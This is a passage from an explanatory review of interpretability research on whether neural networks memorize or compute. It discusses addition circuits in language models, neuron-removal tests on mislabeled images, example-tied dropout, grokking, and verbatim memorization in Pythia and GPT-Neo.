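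So the distinction between memorized lookup and general mechanism doesn't apply to a unit in isolation. A circuit can contain stored entries and still answer new sums correctly, so finding such entries doesn't show that the model memorized the behavior, and correct answers on new sums don't rule them out.

Researchers could also hold out a digit pair instead of whole sums, by training a model on sums that never pair a 6 with a 9. A table of digit pairs would then have no entry for 6 and 9, but a mechanism that calculates the last digit might still get those sums' last digit right.

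### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a calculation of this kind for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They began with how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J, part of the activation for a number changes steadily as the number grows, and other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and described the activation for a number *a* as a combination of nine quantities:

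$$a, \quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which the numbers go around once every *T* steps. The circles and the straight line together form what the paper calls a helix.

When numbers are represented as points on a circle, a model can add them by rotation. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way around, at 216 degrees, and 59 is nine tenths of the way around, at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The remaining 180 degrees is five tenths of the circle, so the sum ends in 5. The same operation works for every pair of digits, so the model doesn't have to store an answer for 6 and 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name taken from earlier work on small networks.

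To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the right number's full activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. The helix evidently captures most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses for addition. It did less well for multiplication and division, where a fit with no assumed shape worked better.

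They then traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. A small share of the neurons was again enough. GPT-J still got 80% of the problems right when about 1% of the neurons were left intact and the rest were replaced with average values.

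The weakest part of the account is the step that combines the two helices. The model could combine them using the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They also note that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses.

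### One adder for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the work on months mentioned earlier, identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group computes the sum's remainder after division by its period, represented as a position on a circle. In Goodfire's example, 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 2, 4 after division by 5 and 4 after division by 10, and 14 fits all three.

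Those periods suit ordinary decimal numbers. A model that treated months as a special subject might be expected to use a circle of 12, and Llama does represent the months on such a circle when it reads them. But Feucht and colleagues found that it adds in base 10 and converts the result into a month afterward. They tested the 28 neurons by zeroing them, and then by zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead. The results below are accuracies in percent, with cyclic questions limited to one cycle:

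| Task | Unaltered model | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The neurons are clearly important for all four tasks, but they are sufficient only in a limited sense, because every other layer was still working. Accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so the model has other ways to get many of the answers, possibly including recalling stored answers. With only the 28 neurons left in the layer, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the list omits some neurons with long periods.

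Moving results between tasks gives better evidence for a shared calculation. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the layer-18 result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. This also worked for month questions that the model normally gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of those tests, inserting the result into a sum produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example. A table of questions and months would not contain the right total for a question that the model answers incorrectly, so the model must have calculated or looked up the total as a separate step.

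Reuse shows that the answer isn't tied to one wording, but the model could still have looked it up. It could store "10 and 20 give 30" once and use that entry for numbers, months and hours. The neurons' activity makes this less likely. For example, one neuron with period 10 responds similarly to 06:00 and 16:00, which we would expect if it responds to last digits but not if it stores one particular sum.

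Naganna and colleagues extend the evidence for reuse to word problems and code. In three Llama models, ablating the neurons shared by the three formats damaged arithmetic in every format, while ablating equally many random neurons had little effect. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

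Despite the percentage, that last result doesn't establish that the failing run was attempting the same calculation. The successful run used the same numbers, and the copied neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, so copying them may have transferred a finished answer.

### Where the accounts disagree

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of addition in Llama-3-8B, describes a field divided between algorithmic and heuristic explanations. Part of the disagreement is only about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how activations encode numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe which problems activate each neuron. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 may be most active when the sum ends in a certain digit, and the labeling procedure would call it a digit-pattern heuristic. The procedure would label a neuron with period 2 as responding to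 odd or even numbers, and one with period 100 could look like a range heuristic on small sums. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found for 36 + 59 also resemble a combination of long and short periods.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, but none of the circles in the helix has a period of 8. They also describe a collection of independent rules, whereas the Clock algorithm first combines the numbers and then reads off the sum. The experiments with months partly support the Clock account, since Llama has the total at layer 18 and converts it into a month later. But to change answers by moving the total along the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the circles are probably not the whole mechanism.

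Removing a memorized entry for 6 and 9 should affect only sums with those digits, while removing the neurons for a whole circle should affect sums of every kind. Feucht and colleagues saw the second pattern in the months task when they zeroed just the two neurons with period 2. Probability moved from the right answers to their neighbors, which have the wrong parity.

Different models may add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, whether circular representations appear depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one a model learns depends on the training method. A mechanism found in GPT-J may therefore be absent from Claude.

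These accounts mostly agree that models add using rules rather than stored sums. Each describes units that respond to properties shared by many problems, and such units should also help with new ones. But none of the experiments compared sums that were in the training data with sums that were not. The Pythia models would suit this comparison because their training data are public and Pythia-6.9B correctly answered 77.2% of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests.

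### What this means for the 15 neurons

In the invented example, zeroing 15 neurons broke all 20 tested sums that pair a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, and no others. About 80 of the remaining 980 sums should also end in 5, such as 27 + 38 and 41 + 54. If the neurons detected results ending in 5, or formed the circle with period 10, many of those should have failed too. The remaining explanations are stored sums or an entry for the digit pair, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The entry is more plausible than it was at the start, because a real model has one. A mixture is also possible, since a network can learn particular wrong sums on top of ordinary addition.

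If the neurons supply only the last digit, the model should still estimate the size of the sum without them, so a wrong answer to 36 + 49 should be close to 85. Near misses would be weak evidence, though, because the model might make the same estimate after losing a stored answer.

A question in another format would be more useful. For example, a film that starts at 16 minutes past the hour and lasts 39 minutes ends at 55 minutes past. A film that starts at 17 minutes past and lasts 38 minutes gives the same answer, but the numbers being added have different final digits. If zeroing the neurons breaks only the first question, the neurons don't depend on the plus sign or on the answer 55. They could still store the sum of 16 and 39 in a form the model uses for both formats, so the researcher also needs to test pairs of numbers that were absent from training.

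If those fail too, whether written in symbols or in words, the neurons apply a rule for the digit pair. Deleting those neurons would then also damage the model's handling of some dates, times and prices, which a researcher who checked only the original 1,000 additions would miss.

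## Whether memorized examples depend on fewer units

In the image classifiers that Maini and colleagues studied in 2023, memorized examples depended on fewer units on average. It doesn't follow that a behavior that depends on few units is probably memorized. The idea that a small number of units suggests memorization comes mainly from that study, and it could be applied to the invented example, where the 15 neurons are a tiny share of a language model. The reasoning would be that one stored answer might need only a few neurons, while a general method of addition would presumably need many.

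Maini and colleagues used three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles). In most of their experiments, they gave 10% of the training images random labels, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. The networks learned almost all of these labels, which gave the researchers a large set of examples they knew were memorized.

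### Which layers contain the wrong labels

Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that the first layers learn general features and the last few layers memorize. Maini and colleagues first tested this by comparing the gradients of clean examples and noisy ones, which had wrong labels, in each layer. An example's gradient describes how its error changes as the weights change, and training uses it to adjust them. The noisy examples contributed about as much as all the clean ones together, although there were nine times as many clean ones, and no layer stood out. The two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions, which the researchers took as a sign that learning the wrong labels interferes with learning the right ones. These results may partly be a matter of arithmetic, though, because the combined gradient was much smaller than either part, and two quantities that nearly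 cancel have to be similar in size and opposite in direction.

Layer rewinding tests what each layer contributes to the finished network. The researchers saved the weights after every pass through the training data, then gave one layer of the finished network its weights from an earlier pass. Until about the 30th of 50 passes, the networks got fewer than 20% of the noisy labels right. Yet rewinding the final layers to before that point hardly reduced the finished network's accuracy on those labels. The layers that mattered varied with the network's design and the dataset, and they were much the same for clean and noisy examples.

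The researchers also reset single layers to their random starting weights and retrained them on clean images only, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, accuracy on the noisy labels climbed to nearly 100% during retraining, so the frozen layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong answers. One retrained layer in an MNIST network reached more than 70% on the noisy labels, then fell below 10% as retraining continued. Such a failure is harder to interpret, because the original layer may have held something essential or retraining may have settled on different weights.

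Wang and colleagues scored single units in image networks trained without labels and also found memorization throughout the network. It increased with depth, but unevenly, and some of the highest-scoring units were in the first layers.

In language models, the layers involved in memorization depend on the task. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four small language models on 12 classification tasks with 15% noisy labels. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They then replaced layers of each model with the corresponding layers of a model trained on the correct labels. Replacing a single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. For the two tasks they examined most closely, undoing all of it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers.

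Early layers mattered more overall, the reverse of the older view. Dankers and Titov explain this by tracking the models' internal representations of noisy examples, which gradually move from layer to layer, away from the other members of their true class and toward the class of their wrong label. Replacing early layers stops this movement before it has gone far. Later layers were more important in tasks where the models did better on new data, such as sorting news articles by topic.

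These findings are compatible with each memorized example depending on few units. One example could depend on five neurons in five different layers, and a thousand noisy examples could each depend on a different five. Dankers and Titov analyzed the noisy examples as a group and note that individual examples may be more localized.

### Counting the neurons behind one answer

To study single examples, Maini and colleagues removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer:

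1. Choose a training image that the network labels as it was trained to.
2. Use gradients to find the neuron whose removal should raise the error on this image most while raising it least on a random batch of other training images.
3. Set that neuron's output to zero.
4. Repeat the search on the altered network until its answer for the chosen image changes.

In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, a "neuron" means a whole channel. The researchers averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with slight noise added, so that the search wouldn't exploit an answer that any small disturbance could change.

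In tests on 1,000 noisy and 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the procedure removed an average of 5.1 neurons for noisy examples and 15.7 for clean ones. More than 90% of the noisy examples required fewer than 10 removals. The removed neurons were spread across several layers in much the same way for both groups.

Accuracy on the remaining training images was about 10% higher after zeroing the neurons found for a noisy example than after zeroing those found for a clean one. Zeroing 5 neurons should do less damage than zeroing 16, and the search was designed to prefer neurons that other images don't need, so some gap should appear even if the network doesn't store its wrong answers separately.

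Maini and colleagues also tried using the removal count to detect wrong labels. They report its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled example has a lower count than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The removal count scored 0.89, so it puts roughly one pair in nine in the wrong order. An older method based on how long a network takes to learn an example scored 0.87, and another based on how quickly the network forgets it scored 0.93.

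### Why a wrong label may be easier to dislodge

A low removal count may mean that the answer was only slightly ahead of its closest rival, rather than that few neurons support it.

Suppose that in a made-up network, 20 neurons each add 1 point to an image's trained label, and the rest of the network favors another label. For a clean image, the rest gives the other label 5 points, so the trained label leads by 15 and changing the answer requires removing 16 of the neurons. For a noisy image, such as a frog labeled "truck", the rest gives "frog" 16 points because most of the network recognizes the frog. The trained label then leads by 4, so removing 5 neurons changes the answer. These counts resemble the real averages, even though exactly 20 neurons support the trained label in both cases.

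Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, measured a related kind of lead, which is how far an image has to change before a network gives a different answer. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, this distance was consistently smaller for the mislabeled images. Their explanation is that a frog labeled "truck" still resembles the frogs labeled "frog", so the network has to draw the boundary between the two classes close around it.

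Theunissen and colleagues changed images instead of removing neurons, so their result doesn't prove that leads explain the removal counts. But it suggests a fairer comparison, in which a researcher matches each noisy example with a clean one whose label has the same lead and counts removals for both. If the noisy examples still needed fewer removals, that would be better evidence for concentrated storage.

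### Why the finding does not reverse

Even if memorized examples reliably depended on few units, many other behaviors might too. The quote-closing circuit and the set of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both sums and dates are small, but neither looks like a store of training answers. A lookup entry for adding final digits 6 and 9 could also consist of very few neurons, so a low removal count for 36 + 49 wouldn't show whether the network had stored that sum.

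A second problem is that memorized examples may be rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a network's 10,000 training examples are memorized, and that a researcher flags every example that takes fewer than 10 removals. Following the result for CIFAR-10, assume that this catches 90% of the memorized examples, or 900. Now assume that 30% of the ordinary examples also fall below the threshold. The 30% is an invented figure, chosen for illustration, although it is compatible with an AUC of 0.89. It adds 2,700 ordinary examples to the flagged group. The share of flagged examples that are memorized is then

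$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = \frac{900}{900 + 2{,}700} = 25\%$$

Three out of four flagged examples are ordinary, even though the test catches nearly all the memorized ones. For half of the flagged examples to be memorized, the share of ordinary examples below the threshold would have to fall from 30% to 10%. If only 1% of the training examples were memorized and the other figures stayed the same, 3% of the flagged examples would be memorized.

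The count could still help a researcher decide which examples to check first, because being flagged raises the chance that an example is memorized from 10% to 25%. The AUC doesn't show how small a flagged example's chance of being memorized may be, because it compares one noisy example with one clean example, regardless of how rare noisy examples are.

Someone applying the method to language models would also need a new threshold. The 90% threshold comes from mislabeled examples in one small image classifier, and nobody has shown that it suits arithmetic or factual recall.

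### Reserving neurons for single examples

The removal counts led Maini and colleagues to ask whether they could choose in advance which neurons would memorize. Their method, example-tied dropout, is the training scheme with reserved neurons mentioned earlier. It adapts dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training.

In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons is always active. Every training example also gets its own small selection from the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on an example they belong to. After training, the researchers switch off all of these reserved neurons and keep the shared ones. With 10% noisy labels, accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

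| Dataset | Clean training images | Noisy training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Accuracy on noisy images is how often the network gives the wrong labels it was trained to give, so the large drops are the intended result. Accuracy on new images rose slightly.

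Having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the effect, because a network with ordinary dropout and a network with most of its weights removed both still learned more than 99% of CIFAR-10's noisy labels. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which adapted the method to language models, proposes that the details shared neurons learn about one example tend to disappear when the network trains on others, while features common to many examples are reinforced. Reserved neurons are inactive for most other examples, so the details stored there remain.

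The separation isn't perfect. When Maini and colleagues increased the share of always-active neurons on CIFAR-10, the network kept more of its accuracy on clean examples but also more of the wrong labels. At one setting, it retained 95.0% of the clean labels and 6.9% of the wrong ones.

Most of the clean images that the network stopped classifying correctly were ambiguous, highly unusual or already mislabeled in the original dataset. The reserved neurons had therefore memorized unaltered examples, which fits Feldman's account of rare images that a network can learn only individually.

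Example-tied dropout shows that training can direct most memorization to chosen neurons. It doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

### Unusual images with correct labels

A random wrong label is an extreme case because it conflicts with everything else the network has learned about the image. In practice, most memorized examples are unusual but correctly labeled. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer experiments without noisy labels, using images that networks usually get wrong when those images are left out of training. They could retrain any single layer on typical images alone and still reach 100% accuracy on the unusual ones. With wrong labels, retraining some layers this way had left accuracy below 100%. The researchers concluded that networks spread the memorization of unusual examples more widely. Another possible explanation is that typical images help more here, since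 an unusual frog shares some features with other frogs, and those features don't help a network label a frog as a truck.

Counting neurons gives somewhat different results. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) repeated the removal procedure on a larger network trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up about 1% of the training photographs, so the network can do well by associating blond hair with women. In a sample of 100 blond men and 100 other people, the blond men required considerably fewer removals, even though their labels were correct.

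Nanfack and Belilovsky then tested the network on new photographs with the neurons removed. In about 75% of cases, zeroing the neurons found for one blond man in the training data improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group, which is normally blond men. A working rule for recognizing blond men should have helped with new photographs of them, so this is better evidence of memorization than the neuron count alone. The neurons might still have applied a rule, but that rule would have to mislead the network about most new cases.

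*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but less convincing result for a network that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the data appear against water and most landbirds against land. Zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 percentage points for birds on the unusual background and by at most 2.15 points for the others.

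You et al. attribute the difference to a few channels that memorize the unusual birds. But before any removal, the network got only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land right, even in training, so it hadn't memorized many of them. Its answers for these groups were probably less secure to begin with. They also found a similar pattern when they chose the channels with the largest weights, without considering which birds those channels affected. We would expect this if the network's accuracy on unusual birds is more sensitive to damage in general.

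Memorized natural text may also be harder to isolate than noise. Ghosal and colleagues removed memorized random strings of tokens from small language models with little harm to the models' general ability, but removing memorized children's stories harmed it more.

### Other neurons that would do as well

The removal procedure finds one set of neurons whose removal changes an answer. It picks the best next neuron at each step and never reconsiders earlier choices, so it may miss a smaller set. Many other sets may also work. In the made-up network with a noisy image, removing any 5 of the 20 supporting neurons changes the answer, and there are 15,504 ways to choose them. A researcher who reported one of these sets as the place where the network stores the label would overlook the other 15 neurons.

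Conflicting results from image generators give a reason for caution. *Finding NeMo* traced copied training images to small groups of neurons. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. It found that different search methods, and different inputs that produce the same image, led to different sets of weights.

### Neurons that store answers and apply a rule

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a case in which the same neurons both memorize and generalize, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that each neuron does only one. They trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained the networks on half of all possible sums, some with deliberately wrong answers, and tested them on sums outside the training data.

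Each neuron has a weight for each of the 113 numbers. Plotted in order, these weights resemble a regular wave with irregular deviations. The waves correspond to positions on circles, like the circles Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered networks got almost all new sums right. The networks had learned the rule, but their stored wrong answers had obscured it. The discarded deviations, tested separately, reproduced many of the wrong answers and were of little use on new sums.

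They then tried to make the same separation by selecting whole neurons. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each could affect the output, kept the highest-ranked ones for the rule, and used the lowest-ranked ones to reproduce the wrong answers. In sufficiently wide networks, the two groups didn't overlap. Keeping only the first group improved accuracy on new sums, but by much less than filtering every neuron had. Also filtering the first group improved accuracy further, but still not as much as filtering every neuron. The discarded neurons must therefore have contained part of the rule, and the retained ones must have contained part of the memorized noise.

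If the 15 neurons in the invented example work this way, zeroing them would remove some stored sums and also weaken a rule. The held-out test would then give an intermediate result, with more failures on the trained sums than on the new ones. Separating the stored sums from the rule would require changes within each neuron. Liu and Lu could make such changes because they knew in advance that waves can solve this kind of addition. Their general-purpose ranking, which doesn't use that knowledge, recovered only part of the rule.

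## Whether stored answers have machinery of their own

A network that has memorized some answers and also learned a rule could produce the memorized answers in two ways. It could have separate units that respond to familiar inputs and bypass the general computation, in which case a researcher can delete the stored answers and leave everything else intact. Or it could run the general computation on every input and store the memorized answers as small adjustments to it. Deleting them would then mean changing units that also handle new inputs, as in Liu and Lu's small networks.

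### Memorizing first and computing later

Research on grokking provides the clearest case of two mechanisms in one network. A network groks when it first gets only its training examples right and then, after much more training on them, begins to get new ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on the same addition task as Liu and Lu's networks, with remainders after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did poorly on the others until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

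The finished network adds by rotation on five circles, much like the Clock algorithm. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could measure the rule and the memorized sums separately throughout training. They measured the rule by keeping only the patterns that belong to the five circles, and memorization by removing those patterns. Both measures changed steadily during the long period when the network still failed on new sums, so the rule formed alongside the memorized sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. Such measures usually require someone to have first worked out the rule by analyzing the finished network.

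Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why the rule replaces the memorized sums. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the error on the training examples, *θ* stands for all the weights, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A mechanism is efficient if it produces high logits with small weights. Every additional training sum makes memorization more expensive, while a rule that already gets the sum right costs no more than before. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the rule is the cheaper solution. Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this and confirmed both. When they continued training a grokked network on a much smaller dataset, it went back to failing on new sums. Networks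 trained near the critical size settled at intermediate accuracy, 83% in one case.

The two mechanisms could share neurons and still produce these results. Nanda and colleagues separated them by the shape of their patterns, and Liu and Lu separated a rule from stored sums within single neurons in the same way.

### Wrong answers that build on right ones

In grokking, the memorized answers are correct, so the network no longer needs them once it has learned the rule. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that needed both the rule and memorized answers, because 5% of their training answers were deliberately wrong.

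Some of these small transformers added numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. In the wrong examples, every digit of the answer was incorrect, as in 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Other transformers answered two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Their training text included the separate facts, that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen, along with thousands of two-hop questions and their answers. A model has to find Drew and then Helen to answer this question if it is new, but it could repeat a memorized wrong answer without finding Drew.

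The models generalized first and memorized later, the opposite order from a grokking network. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition model gave the right first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it switched to the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still getting new sums right. Du and colleagues focused on the first digit because it largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit of a memorized sum, the model completed the true total almost perfectly.

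They used the logit lens to check whether the finished model still worked out the right answer internally. This method applies the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into logits, to an earlier layer, showing the answer the model would give if it stopped there. After the third of the four layers, the right digit had the highest logit for about 50% of the mislabeled sums, and the memorized digit for about 10%. After the fourth layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

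The 50% may reflect only a partial sum, because adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry would also give the right first digit about half the time. But a model that looked up 7143 directly would not need to compute even a partial sum. In the two-hop model, a simple classifier identified the right person from a middle layer for more than 30% of the mislabeled questions, compared with 5% by chance. A larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, trained from scratch on the same addition task, also had right answers in its early layers and wrong ones in its later layers.

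A right answer in the middle layers could be a by-product that plays no part in producing the wrong one. To check, Du and colleagues compared the circuit for new examples with the circuit for memorized wrong answers, and found that the first often lay inside the second. This is weak evidence for addition, because the memorization circuit included a very large share of the model's connections, and a circuit that large would contain most of any other.

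Their test on the two-hop model is more direct. They trained classifiers to identify the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the residual stream. They then deleted the directions the classifiers used and repeated the process until the classifiers' accuracy fell below 10%. The deletion substantially reduced the probability of memorized wrong answers, especially in an early layer, though it harmed right answers to new questions more. So the memorized answers seem to depend on identifying the intermediate person, even though the model could in principle produce them without that step.

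Some of the damage may have other causes. A classifier for 20 people can use as many as 20 directions, while each of the two control deletions removed only one. Since "the mentor of Adam" always means Drew, information about Drew also helps identify the question, so deleting it could impair a lookup that never used Drew as a reasoning step.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the models recognize a memorized question by matching all of its parts. If they do, hiding any part should make the stored answer unavailable. The researchers restricted selected attention heads so that each token could attend only to itself. In the two-hop model, blocking the heads that read the person's name or either of the two relations severely damaged answers to new questions but affected memorized ones less. In the addition model, new sums depended mostly on the heads that read the leading digits, while memorized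 sums suffered about equally when the model lost the leading digits or the second digits. The memorized lookup therefore doesn't work like a table with one entry per question. The models apparently link each memorized answer to several parts of the input and can often still produce it when one part is hidden.

In the addition model, the researchers could observe the adjustment in single neurons. They compared the finished model with a copy saved at step 1,000, which still answered the mislabeled sums correctly. One neuron in the early copy was active when the total was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, much like the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. In the finished model it had nearly the same pattern, but with scattered exceptions, which Du and colleagues call outlier heuristics. One exception was 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labeled 6108 in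 training. The neuron's activation on this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the early copy's neuron activations in the higher layers removed much of the memorization and barely affected performance on new sums.

An ordinary ablation experiment could miss this kind of storage. The neuron is already almost inactive on 3536 + 4028, so zeroing it should leave the wrong answer in place but weaken correct answers between 7,000 and 9,000. A researcher who saw only that result would conclude that the neuron applies a rule and stores nothing.

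These networks had an easy rule to learn, and at most 10% of their training answers were wrong in any version of the experiment. The findings may not extend to a list of random phone numbers, which follows no rule.

### Memorized passages and ordinary prediction

A model may be able to predict much of a memorized passage from general knowledge of language, even though the passage has no "right answer" that the model could compute first. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model relies on that knowledge. They took a partly trained Pythia model and continued training two copies on the same data. For one copy, they also inserted at regular intervals passages from web pages newer than the original data. The other copy, the control, never saw these passages.

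In a model with 160 million parameters, the control correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first copy had memorized. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues patched activations in the opening words of memorized passages and found that many later tokens didn't depend on them. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one, and the object of a verb depended on the verb, as in any other text. No single activation in the opening words determined the whole passage.

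They then copied activations from the first model into the control. This could make the control produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. To measure how much a given MLP layer had changed, they compared three versions of the transfer. The control could produce the memorized token with the MLP left out of the transfer (in a share *p*<sub>none</sub> of cases), with the first model's input going into the control's own MLP (*p*<sub>in</sub>), or with the first model's MLP output inserted directly (*p*<sub>out</sub>). The ratio

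$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

is the part of the layer's effect that the control's own weights can reproduce. If the three shares were 10%, 34% and 50%, *R* would be 24/40 = 0.6. In most attention and MLP layers *R* was above 0.5. It was around 0.3 in a few of the early layers, which probably store some of the memorized information.

The two copies started with the same weights and then trained on almost the same data, so their layers would be similar, and *R* high, even if a few units served only the memorized passages. The tokens that the control predicted unaided are better evidence that ordinary prediction supplies part of a memorized passage.

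Huang and colleagues also inserted passages with their tokens in random order into the training data. If a model stored passages under some unique identifier, scrambled text should be at least as easy to memorize as ordinary text, because its rare combinations of tokens make it easy to identify. But in most tests the models memorized less scrambled text than ordinary text, and more fully trained models memorized more of both. After seeing a passage just once, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced on average no more than about 12 tokens of ordinary text and 5 of scrambled text.

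### Starting a passage and continuing it

If ordinary prediction fills in much of a memorized passage, the part specific to memorization may be the step that starts recall. Lasy and colleagues looked for this step in GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model. They shortened the prompts for memorized Wikipedia passages until the model was about to depart from the original text. From these prompts they built two sets of comparisons, one to find the connections that start recall and one to find those that keep it going.

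The circuit for starting recall had 141 connections, and the smallest circuit for continuing it had 14. Patching the starting circuit also affected continuation, reducing the share of cases in which the model gave the memorized next token from 97% to about 13%. The continuing circuits did less well at starting recall, with a faithfulness of 0.41 for the smallest and about 0.7 for one with 141 connections.

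The continuing circuit may partly complete formulaic biographies, for example by following "is a Pakistani field" with "hockey". The evidence for a dedicated starting circuit is also limited, because that circuit worked poorly when Lasy and colleagues patched in zeros or averages instead of activations from a matching prompt. The starting circuit may describe the difference between two carefully paired prompts better than it describes how recall begins in general.

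### Passages with many copies and with few

Eichin and colleagues approached the problem through training, by estimating which updates to the weights help a model remember a passage and which make it forget. They studied recited passages, which have many copies in the training data, and recollected ones, which have few, and left out program code and repeating patterns. For a passage *x*, an update's contribution to the change in error is

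$$-\lVert g_x\rVert \, \lVert u\rVert \, \cos(g_x, u)$$

Here *u* is the amount the update subtracts from the weights, and *g<sub>x</sub>* is the gradient of the error on *x*, averaged over the step. A positive cosine means the update improves the model's memory of the passage, and a negative one means it causes forgetting. If the cosine is close to zero, the update changes the model without affecting its memory of the passage.

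In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a passage and the update from training on it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages the model hadn't memorized. Updates from other training text had a negative cosine with recited passages, so ordinary training kept weakening them, mainly in the lowest layers. This would explain why recited passages need many copies. For recollected passages, the cosine with other updates was close to zero. They seem to lie in directions that other training barely disturbs, which would allow them to survive with few copies.

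Recited passages therefore fit the hypothesis of shared machinery, while recollected passages look more like separate storage. But passages that the model had not memorized also had cosines near zero with other updates. Directions that other updates leave undisturbed may help explain why a memory lasts, but not why the model formed it. The figures are also estimates from simulated training steps, with only 32 passages in each group.

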